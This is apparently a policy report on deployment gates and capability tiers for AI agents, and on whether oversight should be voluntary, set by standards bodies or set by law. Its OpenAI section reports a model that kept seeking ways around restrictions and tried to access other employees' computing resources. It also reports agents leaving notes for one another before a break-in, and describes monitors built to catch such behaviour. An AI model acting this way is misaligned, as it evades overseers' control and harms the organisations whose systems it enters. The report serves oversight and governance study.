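# Deployment gates for AI agents: mandatory or voluntary, and who should set them

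## What a deployment gate is and how agents are sorted into tiers

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps by acting on other software, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. Most agents today combine a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with programs that the model can operate. A deployment gate is a decision point at which someone must show specified evidence before an organisation releases an agent or lets it do more without a person's approval.

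Companies already run agents in large numbers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft linked to the benchmarking group MLCommons, reports that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on an in-house platform. It also reports that the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 code changes per week that agents wrote and humans reviewed.

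Researchers, companies and public bodies have published many schemes for deciding how far to trust AI agents. Most grade agents by what they can do and call for more evidence at each higher grade, and most are voluntary. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes the guidance in several of the best-known frameworks as largely voluntary. The closest it finds to a binding instrument is the European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers wrote before agents were common. People still disagree about whether gates should be mandatory and who should set them. The three main proposals are to leave this to the organisations that build and run the agents, to standards bodies, or to the law.

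### Agents, tools and tiers

Definitions of "agent" vary. One scale in the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reserves the word for fully autonomous AI, although most AI agents are not fully autonomous. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a more workable definition, in which an agent receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, calls tools to carry them out, observes the results, revises its plan and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The definition also includes human oversight that happens much less often than the agent acts. Gates matter largely because oversight is so infrequent. A person who checks once an hour cannot stop a mistake the agent made in the first minute.

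A tool is any program that the agent can call, such as a web search, a database or a payment interface. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts permissions between the agent and its tools, following the principle of least privilege, which gives the agent only the access that its job needs. The organisation that puts the agent to work (the deployer) usually decides those permissions, rather than the company that trains the model (the developer).

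Suppose a payments company runs a maintenance agent for the servers that process its customers' transactions. At tier 1, the agent reads the servers' logs and reports faults. At tier 2, it drafts changes that an engineer reviews and applies. At tier 3, it applies reversible changes itself within set limits, such as restoring an earlier setting on one server at a time. At tier 4, it changes live production systems without supervision.

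Capability tiers group agents by what they can do through their tools without a person's approval. A gate stands between each tier and the next, and the conditions for passing it are called readiness criteria. For example, Syed and colleagues require that, before deployment, the agent has passed its tests in a staging environment (a rehearsal copy of the live system), monitoring is running, and procedures exist for responding to incidents and rolling back changes. Other criteria set a maximum error rate or require a named owner.

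Agents can also lose a tier. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, requires an agent to spend at least three to eight work cycles at its current tier, depending on the tier, before it can move up. A single critical error moves it down immediately, and any team member can trigger the demotion without formal approval. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, demotes an agent automatically if a model upgrade pushes a tracked metric past its threshold.

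### The CAGE-1 ladder

Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, an independent technical report on agents inside large organisations, sets out five readiness levels.

| Level | What the agent gains | What Sure asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Experimental | A sandbox, meaning an isolated test environment | No production access, no sensitive data, no tools that change anything |
| 1, Assisted | Retrieving and summarising approved information | People remain fully responsible for carrying out any action |
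| 2, Supervised | Preparing actions | A person's approval before an action runs |
| 3, Controlled | Executing limited actions itself | Defined authority, policy, monitoring and evidence boundaries; a formal evaluation if the deployment is high-risk |
| 4, Assured | Executing approved workflows | Policy enforcement while the agent runs, continuous monitoring, audit records, safe failure, replayable proof of decisions and periodic review; a formal evaluation if the deployment is high-risk |

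Sure advises most organisations to begin at levels 1 and 2. The maintenance agent's four tiers roughly match levels 1 to 4. Sure's top level is more restricted than "unsupervised" suggests, because an agent at that level runs only workflows that someone has already approved.

The amount of evidence required depends more on the consequences of a deployment than on the agent's rung. A support agent that summarises public help pages needs less evidence than one that can issue refunds. In a full evaluation, the assessor first writes down the agent's boundary (its tasks, data, tools and owner) and the controls it must obey. The assessor then builds scenarios that include ordinary work, stale data, missing approvals, attempts at tool misuse and false information planted in the agent's memory. The assessor watches each step of the agent's behaviour, then scores the agent on twelve dimensions, including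 authority, tool safety, human oversight and failure behaviour.

Those scores also run from 0 to 4, but they measure how well the organisation controls the agent's behaviour. A 1 means that control depends on manual review, a 2 that someone has documented it, a 3 that software enforces it at runtime, and a 4 that the organisation can also monitor it and replay the evidence. High-risk dimensions should reach 3 or 4 before the agent enters production. The supporting file has twelve artefacts, including a card that describes the agent, a matrix of who may authorise what, a register of permitted tools, and a decision record that states whether the organisation approved, restricted or rejected the deployment.

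Sure focuses most on the moment just before an action takes effect. In one example, a finance agent receives a request to pay a vendor $75,000, and company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but the system must hold it, mark it as having no effect and issue a receipt that records the failed condition. Once an approver signs, replaying the same request should let the payment through. Another example is close to the maintenance agent. An IT operations agent notices a degraded service and proposes to restart a production component. In the uncontrolled version, it goes straight from diagnosis to restart, using credentials inherited from its tools. In the controlled version, the system classifies the restart as a change to production, estimates how much else it could disrupt, checks the permitted change window and routes high-impact actions to an approver.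 A log written afterwards would show what happened in both versions, but only the check beforehand could prevent the restart.

Sure says these scenarios are invented, and the proposal to validate the framework by trying it on three to five agents with different stakes is still only a proposal. Sure also says that CAGE-1 is not a product certification or a regulatory safe harbour.

### Sorting by consequence

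Syed and colleagues sort deployments by the harm a failure could cause. Their Critical tier covers irreversible harm, as in healthcare or critical infrastructure, and requires formal safety analysis, independent red-teaming (deliberate attack by outsiders), advance regulatory approval where it applies, and a person who can intervene before the harm becomes irreversible. The High tier covers significant but recoverable harm, as in code deployment or managing financial accounts, and requires extensive structured testing and documented oversight. Moderate uses, such as scheduling, need standardised evaluation and automated monitoring. Low uses, such as information retrieval or drafting that a person reviews, need only a light self-assessment. This too is their own proposal, and they state that nobody has validated the wider framework in practice.

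The two schemes sort the maintenance agent differently. Reading logs and drafting changes for an engineer both look Low on the consequence scale, so tiers 1 and 2 merge. Tiers 3 and 4 both look like code deployment, which is High, unless someone decides that a payments system counts as critical infrastructure. Liu and colleagues would sort the agent differently again, because they score it from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts it in the top of their three tiers. An agent that can only read logs would reach that tier if the logs contain regulated customer data, because it would score 3 on data sensitivity. Both placements are defensible, since Liu and colleagues count the risk of leaking data as well as the operational damage that most of Syed and colleagues' examples concern.

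A deeper problem with any single ladder is that it combines two properties, which Safin and Balta (2026) separate in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. Agency is what the agent's tools and data allow it to perceive and affect, and autonomy is how little a person takes part. An agent that scans new legislation all day without supervision has high autonomy but low agency, because it has only read access. An agent that files official notices, each on an official's explicit command, has low autonomy but higher agency. A single ladder has to rank one above the other, which can mislead. Hsu and colleagues judge that, on the type of action alone, a fully autonomous read-only agent carries less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

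Safin and Balta also treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. This matters for tier 3. The maintenance agent can restore a server setting in seconds, but that does not undo the payments that failed in the meantime, so "reversible" needs a definition before it can serve as a criterion.

An agent's tier also depends on how people use it, not just on its configuration. Hsu and colleagues count a deployment as one in which a person must approve every material action only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time, edit some proposals and reject others. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, they classify the agent one tier higher, whatever its settings. By that rule, an engineer at the payments company who clicks "approve" on every draft has moved the agent from tier 2 to something like tier 3 without anyone deciding to.

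### Agent tiers and model thresholds

Developers also set thresholds for the model itself. A model capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattack, that triggers extra safeguards wherever the model is used. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

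On 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can, "with the right tools and access", find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them without step-by-step human direction. This finding concerns what the model could do if somebody equipped it, whereas an agent tier concerns what a particular deployer has equipped it to do.

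A model's capability rating and an agent's permission tier don't always match. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate activity, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or the coding product Codex may have to review a flagged action, while a flagged task sent through OpenAI's API stops. A maintenance agent built on Astra could therefore halt at tier 1, while reading logs, because of a rating that has nothing to do with its permissions. A model far below every threshold can still take down a payment system if the deployer gives it an administrator's password.

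One model can therefore sit in two tiers at once. Hsu and colleagues start from the point that an agent in a sandbox with read-only credentials poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials, so a vendor's own rating cannot settle the tier. In practice, the difference can be as small as a change of mode within one program. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents whose read-only mode denies every capability that changes anything, whose workspace mode allows controlled file edits, and whose full-access mode allows most operations. Astra answers questions in ChatGPT and, according to the model's safety documentation (OpenAI, 2026), also powers "dots", a line of always-on agents.

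The clearest worked example comes from ExxonMobil. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each system twice on five-level scales, once for what it can technically do and once for what the company allows it to do. One of their agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It has level-four capability because it can plan and complete a repair job from a bare instruction, but the company runs it at permission level three because an unchecked repair could corrupt other data downstream. A person supervises it and approves the consequential steps. Zheng and colleagues add that the company could lower the agent's permission by another level, so that it only recommends repairs for people to carry out, without reassessing its capability. In their scheme, technical ability limits how high a tier an agent can be given, and the organisation chooses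 the tier within that limit.

### Who sets, who checks, who enforces

The phrase "mandatory gate" covers three separate jobs: setting (writing the criterion), checking (judging whether the agent meets it), and enforcing (stopping deployment if it doesn't).

One organisation can do all three jobs. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI defines the thresholds, its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and its leadership makes the final decision. Other designs separate the jobs. Hsu and colleagues propose a single standard format for claims about an agent, with levels of assurance that differ in how the claims are checked and by whom. At the first level, a financial institution compiles its own documents and settings and runs no tests. At the next, it tests its own agent. At the highest, a qualified independent assessor runs the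 same tests and signs the result.

Enforcement is easy to overlook because software can appear to provide it. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a readiness score with "hard blocks". If a mandatory control fails, the software caps the total below the level needed for release, so good marks elsewhere cannot make up for the failure. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose product computes the score. The rule is sensible, but a "blocked" verdict prevents a release only if the release system or a person with authority stops it.

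The force behind a gate varies as well, roughly in this order for the maintenance agent:

- **Internal policy.** The payments company writes its own gate and can waive it. ExxonMobil's scheme is of this type.
- **Contract.** A partner bank refuses to connect unless the company shows an assessment of the agent. Failure costs the company the business.
- **Certification.** An outside body checks the company against a published standard and can withhold the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, works this way; it is voluntary, and it covers the organisation's management system, not the individual agent.
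- **Legal duty.** A statute penalises the company for deploying an agent that has not passed, though the company may still do the checking.
- **Prior approval.** The company may not deploy until a public authority has said yes.

A voluntary document can become binding in practice without any change to its text. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on agent standards, which it described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* as a way to help people adopt agents with confidence. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early, before the resulting standards influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions. Buyers or bank examiners would then be enforcing a voluntary standard. For now, examiners have little to rely on. Hsu and colleagues point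 out that the model-risk guidance US banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

Whether a gate is mandatory is also separate from who writes its content. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), on agents that analyse satellite images in disasters, sets out a staged protocol that "fixes the structure, not the numbers". In one stage, the agent works on live events but nobody releases its output. The operational user chooses the thresholds. A legislature could make such a protocol compulsory and still leave every threshold to the deployer. The payments company would then face a penalty for moving its maintenance agent to tier 3 before the agent had passed a test, but the company could write a test that the agent already passes.

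## The case for leaving gates to the organisations that build and run agents

Supporters of voluntary gates accept the risk that a company will write itself an easy test because they expect outsiders to write worse tests. They think the organisation that runs an agent knows most about what could go wrong and can change its rules fastest when something does.

The danger from the maintenance agent depends on details that no public document contains: which servers it can reach, whether a bad setting would affect one merchant or all of them, how long a rollback takes at the busiest hour and who is on call that night. The payments company knows these details, but even the developer of the underlying model often doesn't. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of agents built on the company's Claude models, acknowledges that its researchers have no reliable way to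 link a customer's separate requests into one session of agent activity and can't see whether someone reviews the agent's work downstream. A regulator could demand a full description of every agent, but each description would go out of date as soon as an engineer changed a permission.

Fixed rules can also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's researchers note that in 2025 many of the most sophisticated agents ran as a single conversation, but by February 2026 some systems of several agents were working autonomously for hours. Suppose a law written for the earlier kind required an engineer to approve every change to a server. A maintenance agent could fix a faulty setting in seconds, but payments might keep failing for twenty minutes while it waited for approval.

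Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, makes the general version of this argument. He warns that premature regulation, or premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived because the main risks are poorly understood. He also argues that waiting for mature research could take decades. He proposes that companies publish rough commitments about what they will do if a model reaches a given ability, then try them out and revise them, much as they release early versions of products. He suggests that critics focus less on how rigorous the first version is than on how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open.

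Learning by revision works best when early mistakes are small. Karnofsky wrote before agents under test had broken into other companies' systems, and even then he acknowledged that moving too slowly could mean tolerating high levels of risk.

The remaining advantage is speed in an emergency. If the maintenance agent misbehaves at six o'clock, the company that owns it can return it to tier 2 by seven, without a hearing or a vote. The company can also loosen the gate just as fast, so the argument depends partly on whether companies keep promises that nobody enforces.

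### Evidence on human approval

Anthropic's study bears on a rule that might appeal to lawmakers: requiring a person to approve everything an agent does. The researchers used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and a record of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose fully automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they chose it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

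Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. The company therefore argues that it is too early to mandate specific patterns of interaction. It writes that requirements such as human approval of every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants policymakers to ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent effectively and intervene.

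The study can't establish that watching is as safe as approving, because it recorded what users did but not what went wrong afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test and review code before they release it. An engineer watching the maintenance agent at tier 3 can't test or review its changes first, because the agent makes them on servers that are already processing payments. Anthropic sells agents, which gives it an interest in rules that let them run without stopping for approval.

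In the wider sample, about 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. These averages look reassuring, but Claude made the classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Deploying fixes to live web applications, the group of actions most like the maintenance agent's, averaged 3.6 out of 10 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. This was among the riskier groups, as the vast majority of actions in the sample were low-risk.

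Even on Anthropic's interpretation, these findings count only against rules that require approval of each step. A legislature could instead require the payments company to prove that an engineer can see what the agent is doing and stop it in time.

The data also raise a difficulty for voluntary gates, because an agent can gain autonomy after passing one as engineers stop checking its proposals. Anthropic concludes that tests before deployment can't fully measure how much autonomy an agent will have in use, and it recommends investing in monitoring after deployment. Supporters of voluntary gates can fairly answer that the company running the agent is in the best position to do this.

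### Two gates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company tightened its own gate for a model that could work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a conjecture in mathematics. OpenAI first allowed limited, monitored internal use, then paused access after staff saw failures that its existing tests had not captured. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

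During the pause, its staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests. They trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, because they had found that models got worse at this as a run went on. They also built a monitor that examines the session as a whole instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. The staff also gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done.

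OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged every action they missed to be low severity. OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

The episode supports both parts of the case for voluntary gates. People who used the model noticed problems that formal tests had missed, and they could act without asking permission. The episode also suggests how a fixed rule might fail. OpenAI found that each step in a series could look acceptable and the series could still lead to a result nobody would have approved. A law requiring approval of each sensitive action would have kept the older method in place.

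However, outsiders have to take much of this on trust. OpenAI published neither the catch rate nor the number of replays, and it notes that the model might not repeat a bad action when replayed. It also decided for itself what counted as low severity, and a payments company might well call one of those cases serious. In that case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing resources, and failed.

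OpenAI's staff also did not notice everything in time. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) that OpenAI researchers traced the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another.

The second gate concerned GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI intended to sell. On 7 August, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI paused this work because the model might be dangerous, without waiting for proof.

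On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. It also gave the model to the federal government for review, a process that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

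When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

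OpenAI gave different users different versions of the same model, which a simple pass-or-fail rule would not have allowed. The first release came 27 days after the public warning. Supporters promise this speed, but the company that earns money from Astra also wrote the threshold and judged the safeguards sufficient.

### The voluntary federal review

The government's part in the Astra decision is based on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified process that measures the model's skill at cyberattack. The developer may then give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release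 the model to other trusted partners, and may work with the officials to choose which partners get early access. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

Trump had walked away from a draft with a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory. Officials finished the detailed framework by the start of August but did not publish it. Nolan reports that it appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the White House briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either term.

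Supporters see the arrangement as a way to add government expertise without giving officials a veto. That expertise matters because a payments company, for example, may know its own servers better than any official does but is much less likely to know what a hostile state could do with the model. OpenAI itself writes in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the federal government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

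Some critics doubt that the review is voluntary in practice. Mondaq's legal analysis, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), suggests that it may prove close to mandatory, because a developer that declines risks national security scrutiny and reputational damage. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, goes further and calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, objected in June to the government's role in choosing trusted partners, warning that an administration could use it against companies it was in conflict with. Tom's Hardware notes that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court.

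Others object to the secrecy, and a bill in Congress would move oversight into a civilian framework. According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or even say whether a review took place. That makes the review almost useless to deployers. The payments company, for example, has to rely on whatever the developer chooses to tell it about whether the model behind its maintenance agent passed.

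### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on what each company should do for itself. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
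- An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

None of these layers is a deployment gate, because the accord does not require a model to pass any test or commit companies to holding back a model that fails. It deals mainly with checking, and each company sets its own criteria and decides what to do when it misses them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, though they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

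In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* gives a fuller reason to favour the accord's design. Developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, so a duty to maintain effective controls and have outsiders test them may stay useful longer than a rule about how to build a model. That reasoning would also support a law that imposed the duty and left the technical details to companies.

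Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also welcomes the accord's flexibility. He argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against a company that breaks its public promises, and that the commitments could help courts distinguish negligence from accident. His reservations include the government's unclear role and whether the arrangement will last. Nothing in the accord stops a signatory from abandoning it.

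Enforcement also requires promises specific enough that a breach is clear. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official at the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. The former official says a government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement because nobody can prove them false. The accord ends with a firmer statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", but a regulator would probably have a stronger case relying on the more specific commitments in a company's own safety framework.

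Many defenders of voluntary gates support them only for now. Anthropic calls it "too early" to mandate particular forms of oversight, Karnofsky warned against premature regulation, and the accord's signatories accept that it may make sense to codify its steps "over time". They don't say how to tell when gates should become mandatory.

A newer voluntary declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, goes somewhat further. Its company signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, Google and Meta have not signed, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

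### When the judge profits from release

The main objection to this approach is that the organisation deciding whether an agent is ready also gains from approving it. Ramos argues in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies should not be the only ones to assess the risks of products they profit from and decide how much risk society should accept. Sanger (2026) notes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that drug companies are not allowed to approve their own drugs.

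Supporters answer that profit also gives companies reasons to be careful. If the maintenance agent stops payments for an hour, the payments company loses fees, may owe compensation and may lose customers. Its board can overrule managers who are in a hurry, and outside auditors can tell the board things those managers would rather leave out.

These restraints work only under certain conditions. Liability deters a company only if someone can prove fault. Reputation matters only if people find out about a problem, and National Law Review notes that the accord does not require companies to publish their audits. The accord also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, or what makes an auditor independent when the company chooses and pays the auditor.

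The case for voluntary gates is more convincing for tier decisions inside a deployer than for the release of a model that could harm outsiders. Much of the damage from a failed maintenance agent falls quickly and visibly on the payments company that deployed it, so the company has good reason to set a demanding gate. When a developer's agent breaks into another firm's systems, much of the damage falls on people who had no say in its release and earn nothing from it. Competition can make this worse, because a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

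### The maintenance agent at tier 3

Under a well-run voluntary system, the engineers who operate the payment servers would write the gate to tier 3, and someone outside the team that built the agent would decide whether the agent had passed. The engineers might count a change as reversible only if undoing it also left no payment lost or duplicated.

The company would start the agent on a few servers that carry no live payments, then let it change one live server while an engineer watched. The engineer would not approve each change, but the company would run drills to check that the engineer could stop the agent within a set time. A monitor would check sequences of actions as well as single ones. Restoring an old setting on one server is a tier 3 action, but an agent that did this on fifty servers in an hour would change the whole system without breaking the limit of one server at a time.

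Any serious failure would return the agent to tier 2 the same day, and the engineers would add that failure to the tests it had to pass before moving up again. They would also rerun the tests whenever the developer updated the model. If the company adopted the accord's structure, a separate internal team and an outside evaluator would check that the controls worked, and both would report to a committee of the board.

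No one outside the company would have to agree to the promotion. If the head of operations wanted the agent at tier 3 before the holiday shopping season and one test was still failing, the company's own staff and directors would decide whether to wait.

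## The case for gates written by standards bodies and checked by certifiers

A consensus standard is a technical document that the members of a standards body agree on. Following one is voluntary unless a law, regulator, contract or insurer requires it. If the payments company followed a published standard, its head of operations might still want the maintenance agent at tier 3 before the holiday season, but could not rewrite the test the agent was failing, because people outside the company would have written it. An outside certifier could also refuse to sign the certificate.

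Supporters expect shared criteria to help buyers compare agents. Hsu and colleagues report that banks, vendors, assessors and regulators each describe agents in their own vocabulary, and that commercial tools for governing agents use their own formats. If a partner bank asks two payments companies about their maintenance agents, one might call its agent "supervised" and the other "semi-autonomous", leaving the bank unsure which agent could stop more payments.

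Small deployers would also gain expertise they can't afford to build. A firm with six engineers probably can't employ people to work out how an agent might fail, as a large bank can, but it can work through a list that other firms compiled from their own failures. A certifier that examines fifty agents a year will also recognise faults that a company with one agent has never seen.

Supporters also argue that a committee can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a statute. This is plausible for a list of tests, although the European Union's experience with AI standards is evidence against it. Hsu and colleagues argue for starting early. If an agent causes serious harm at a bank before a shared framework exists, they expect regulators to respond with coarse rules that hold back useful agents as well as dangerous ones.

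### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Large buyers can make a standard binding by refusing to buy from anyone who ignores it, and governments are the largest buyers. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) cites a 1995 US statute that directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary bodies to carry out policy, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A private contract, such as the partner bank's, works the same way on a smaller scale.

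An insurer can refuse to cover losses caused by an uncertified agent, or charge more to cover them. Since the insurer pays the claims, it has a reason to care whether the certification test predicts failures.

A regulator can also announce that following a standard counts as complying with the law. A company may still use another method if it persuades the regulator that the method is as good, but many companies would rather follow the standard. Aviation regulators treat DO-178C, an industry standard for aircraft software, this way.

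Standards bodies also have less formal influence. Pillsbury notes that many organisations already treat NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework as the "lodestar" for their own programmes.

How well a standard protects outsiders depends on which of these routes makes it binding. The partner bank will insist on tests that protect itself, but it has little reason to pay for a test that protects a stranger whose systems the agent might damage. A liability insurer has more reason, because it could have to pay the stranger's claim, but only if the company buys liability insurance and the policy covers agents.

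### What exists for agents

Most of the published documents are not yet usable as gates. In September 2026, Hsu and colleagues still could not point to a published standard for stating, in testable form, what a deployed agent may do, how autonomously, in what setting and with what containment.

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, is at an early stage. Its staff asked the public about the security of agents, scheduled listening sessions on barriers to adoption, and published a concept paper on how to identify agents and limit their permissions. Pillsbury expects the work to extend to methods for testing agents. NIST also plans overlays for agents, which are selections from its existing catalogue of security controls, adapted to a particular use. Federal agencies already have to use that catalogue, so an overlay could reach government deployments quickly. An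 overlay could include a control under which the payments company would give its maintenance agent separate credentials, but it probably wouldn't specify how many failed repairs are too many.

SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) quotes Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Cobalt Labs, who welcomes industry-led standards but warns that they "will not prevent abuse" without continuous testing and simulated attacks. His firm sells such tests, but the warning is reasonable for software that changes as often as agents do.

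ISO/IEC 42001 is much further along, since accredited certifiers already audit companies against it. According to Hadfield and Clark, the standard requires a business to adopt an AI policy, choose objectives such as fairness, assess impacts, keep records and employ competent staff. The business decides the technical detail. Hsu and colleagues call it the existing regime closest to certifiability. But it covers only the management system, so the payments company could hold a valid certificate even if its maintenance agent failed a rollback test.

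Singapore has produced more material specifically about agents. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can reach, make named people accountable, test the agent before deployment and release it gradually. In May 2026 Singapore hosted an international meeting of researchers, developers and officials, which led to a list of ten principles for managing agents. These include least privilege, interruptibility and, under testing, "validated deployment". Under a principle like this, the payments company is expected to test its agent but decides for itself what counts as passing.

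The Monetary Authority of Singapore went into more technical detail in July 2026. Hsu and colleagues describe its reference model for financial agents, in which software checks the agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action. These checks could stop the maintenance agent from changing a second server while the first was still recovering, but they would not determine whether the agent should be at tier 3.

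The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes that agents pass through "phase gates" as they move from design to release to monitored operation. The organisation sets minimum requirements for each gate beforehand. The paper also proposes a written authorisation for each deployment that records the agent's scope, controls, evidence and accountable owners. The Forum presents the scheme as an early contribution towards standardisation.

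AIUC-1 comes closest to a certificate for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures agents, launched it in 2025. It combines requirements in areas such as security and reliability with an outside audit, technical tests and access to insurance. Access to insurance gives companies a commercial reason to get certified, which a set of principles lacks. However, AIUC-1 is one company's standard, and it is too new for there to have been much time to learn whether certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones.

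### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues' own proposal gives the most detailed picture of what a standard for agents might contain. Their Agent Reliability Profile is a signed record for a single deployment. It makes one claim, that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary, and it defines the boundary on four axes. The maintenance agent at tier 3 might look like this:

| Axis | What the company must state | The maintenance agent |
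|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier, T0 to T4 | How much the agent does alone, and who or what takes over when it can't continue | T3 if it hands the problem to an engineer; T4 if it needs no approval and software puts the server into a tested safe state |
| Operational design domain | The use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure | IT operations on servers that process live payments |
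| Action class | Which of twelve classes of action the agent may and may not take | Reading logs and restoring settings permitted; altering permissions prohibited |
| Control envelope | Which safeguards surround the agent, from a catalogue of 55 | One-server limit, tested rollback, complete logs, kill switch |

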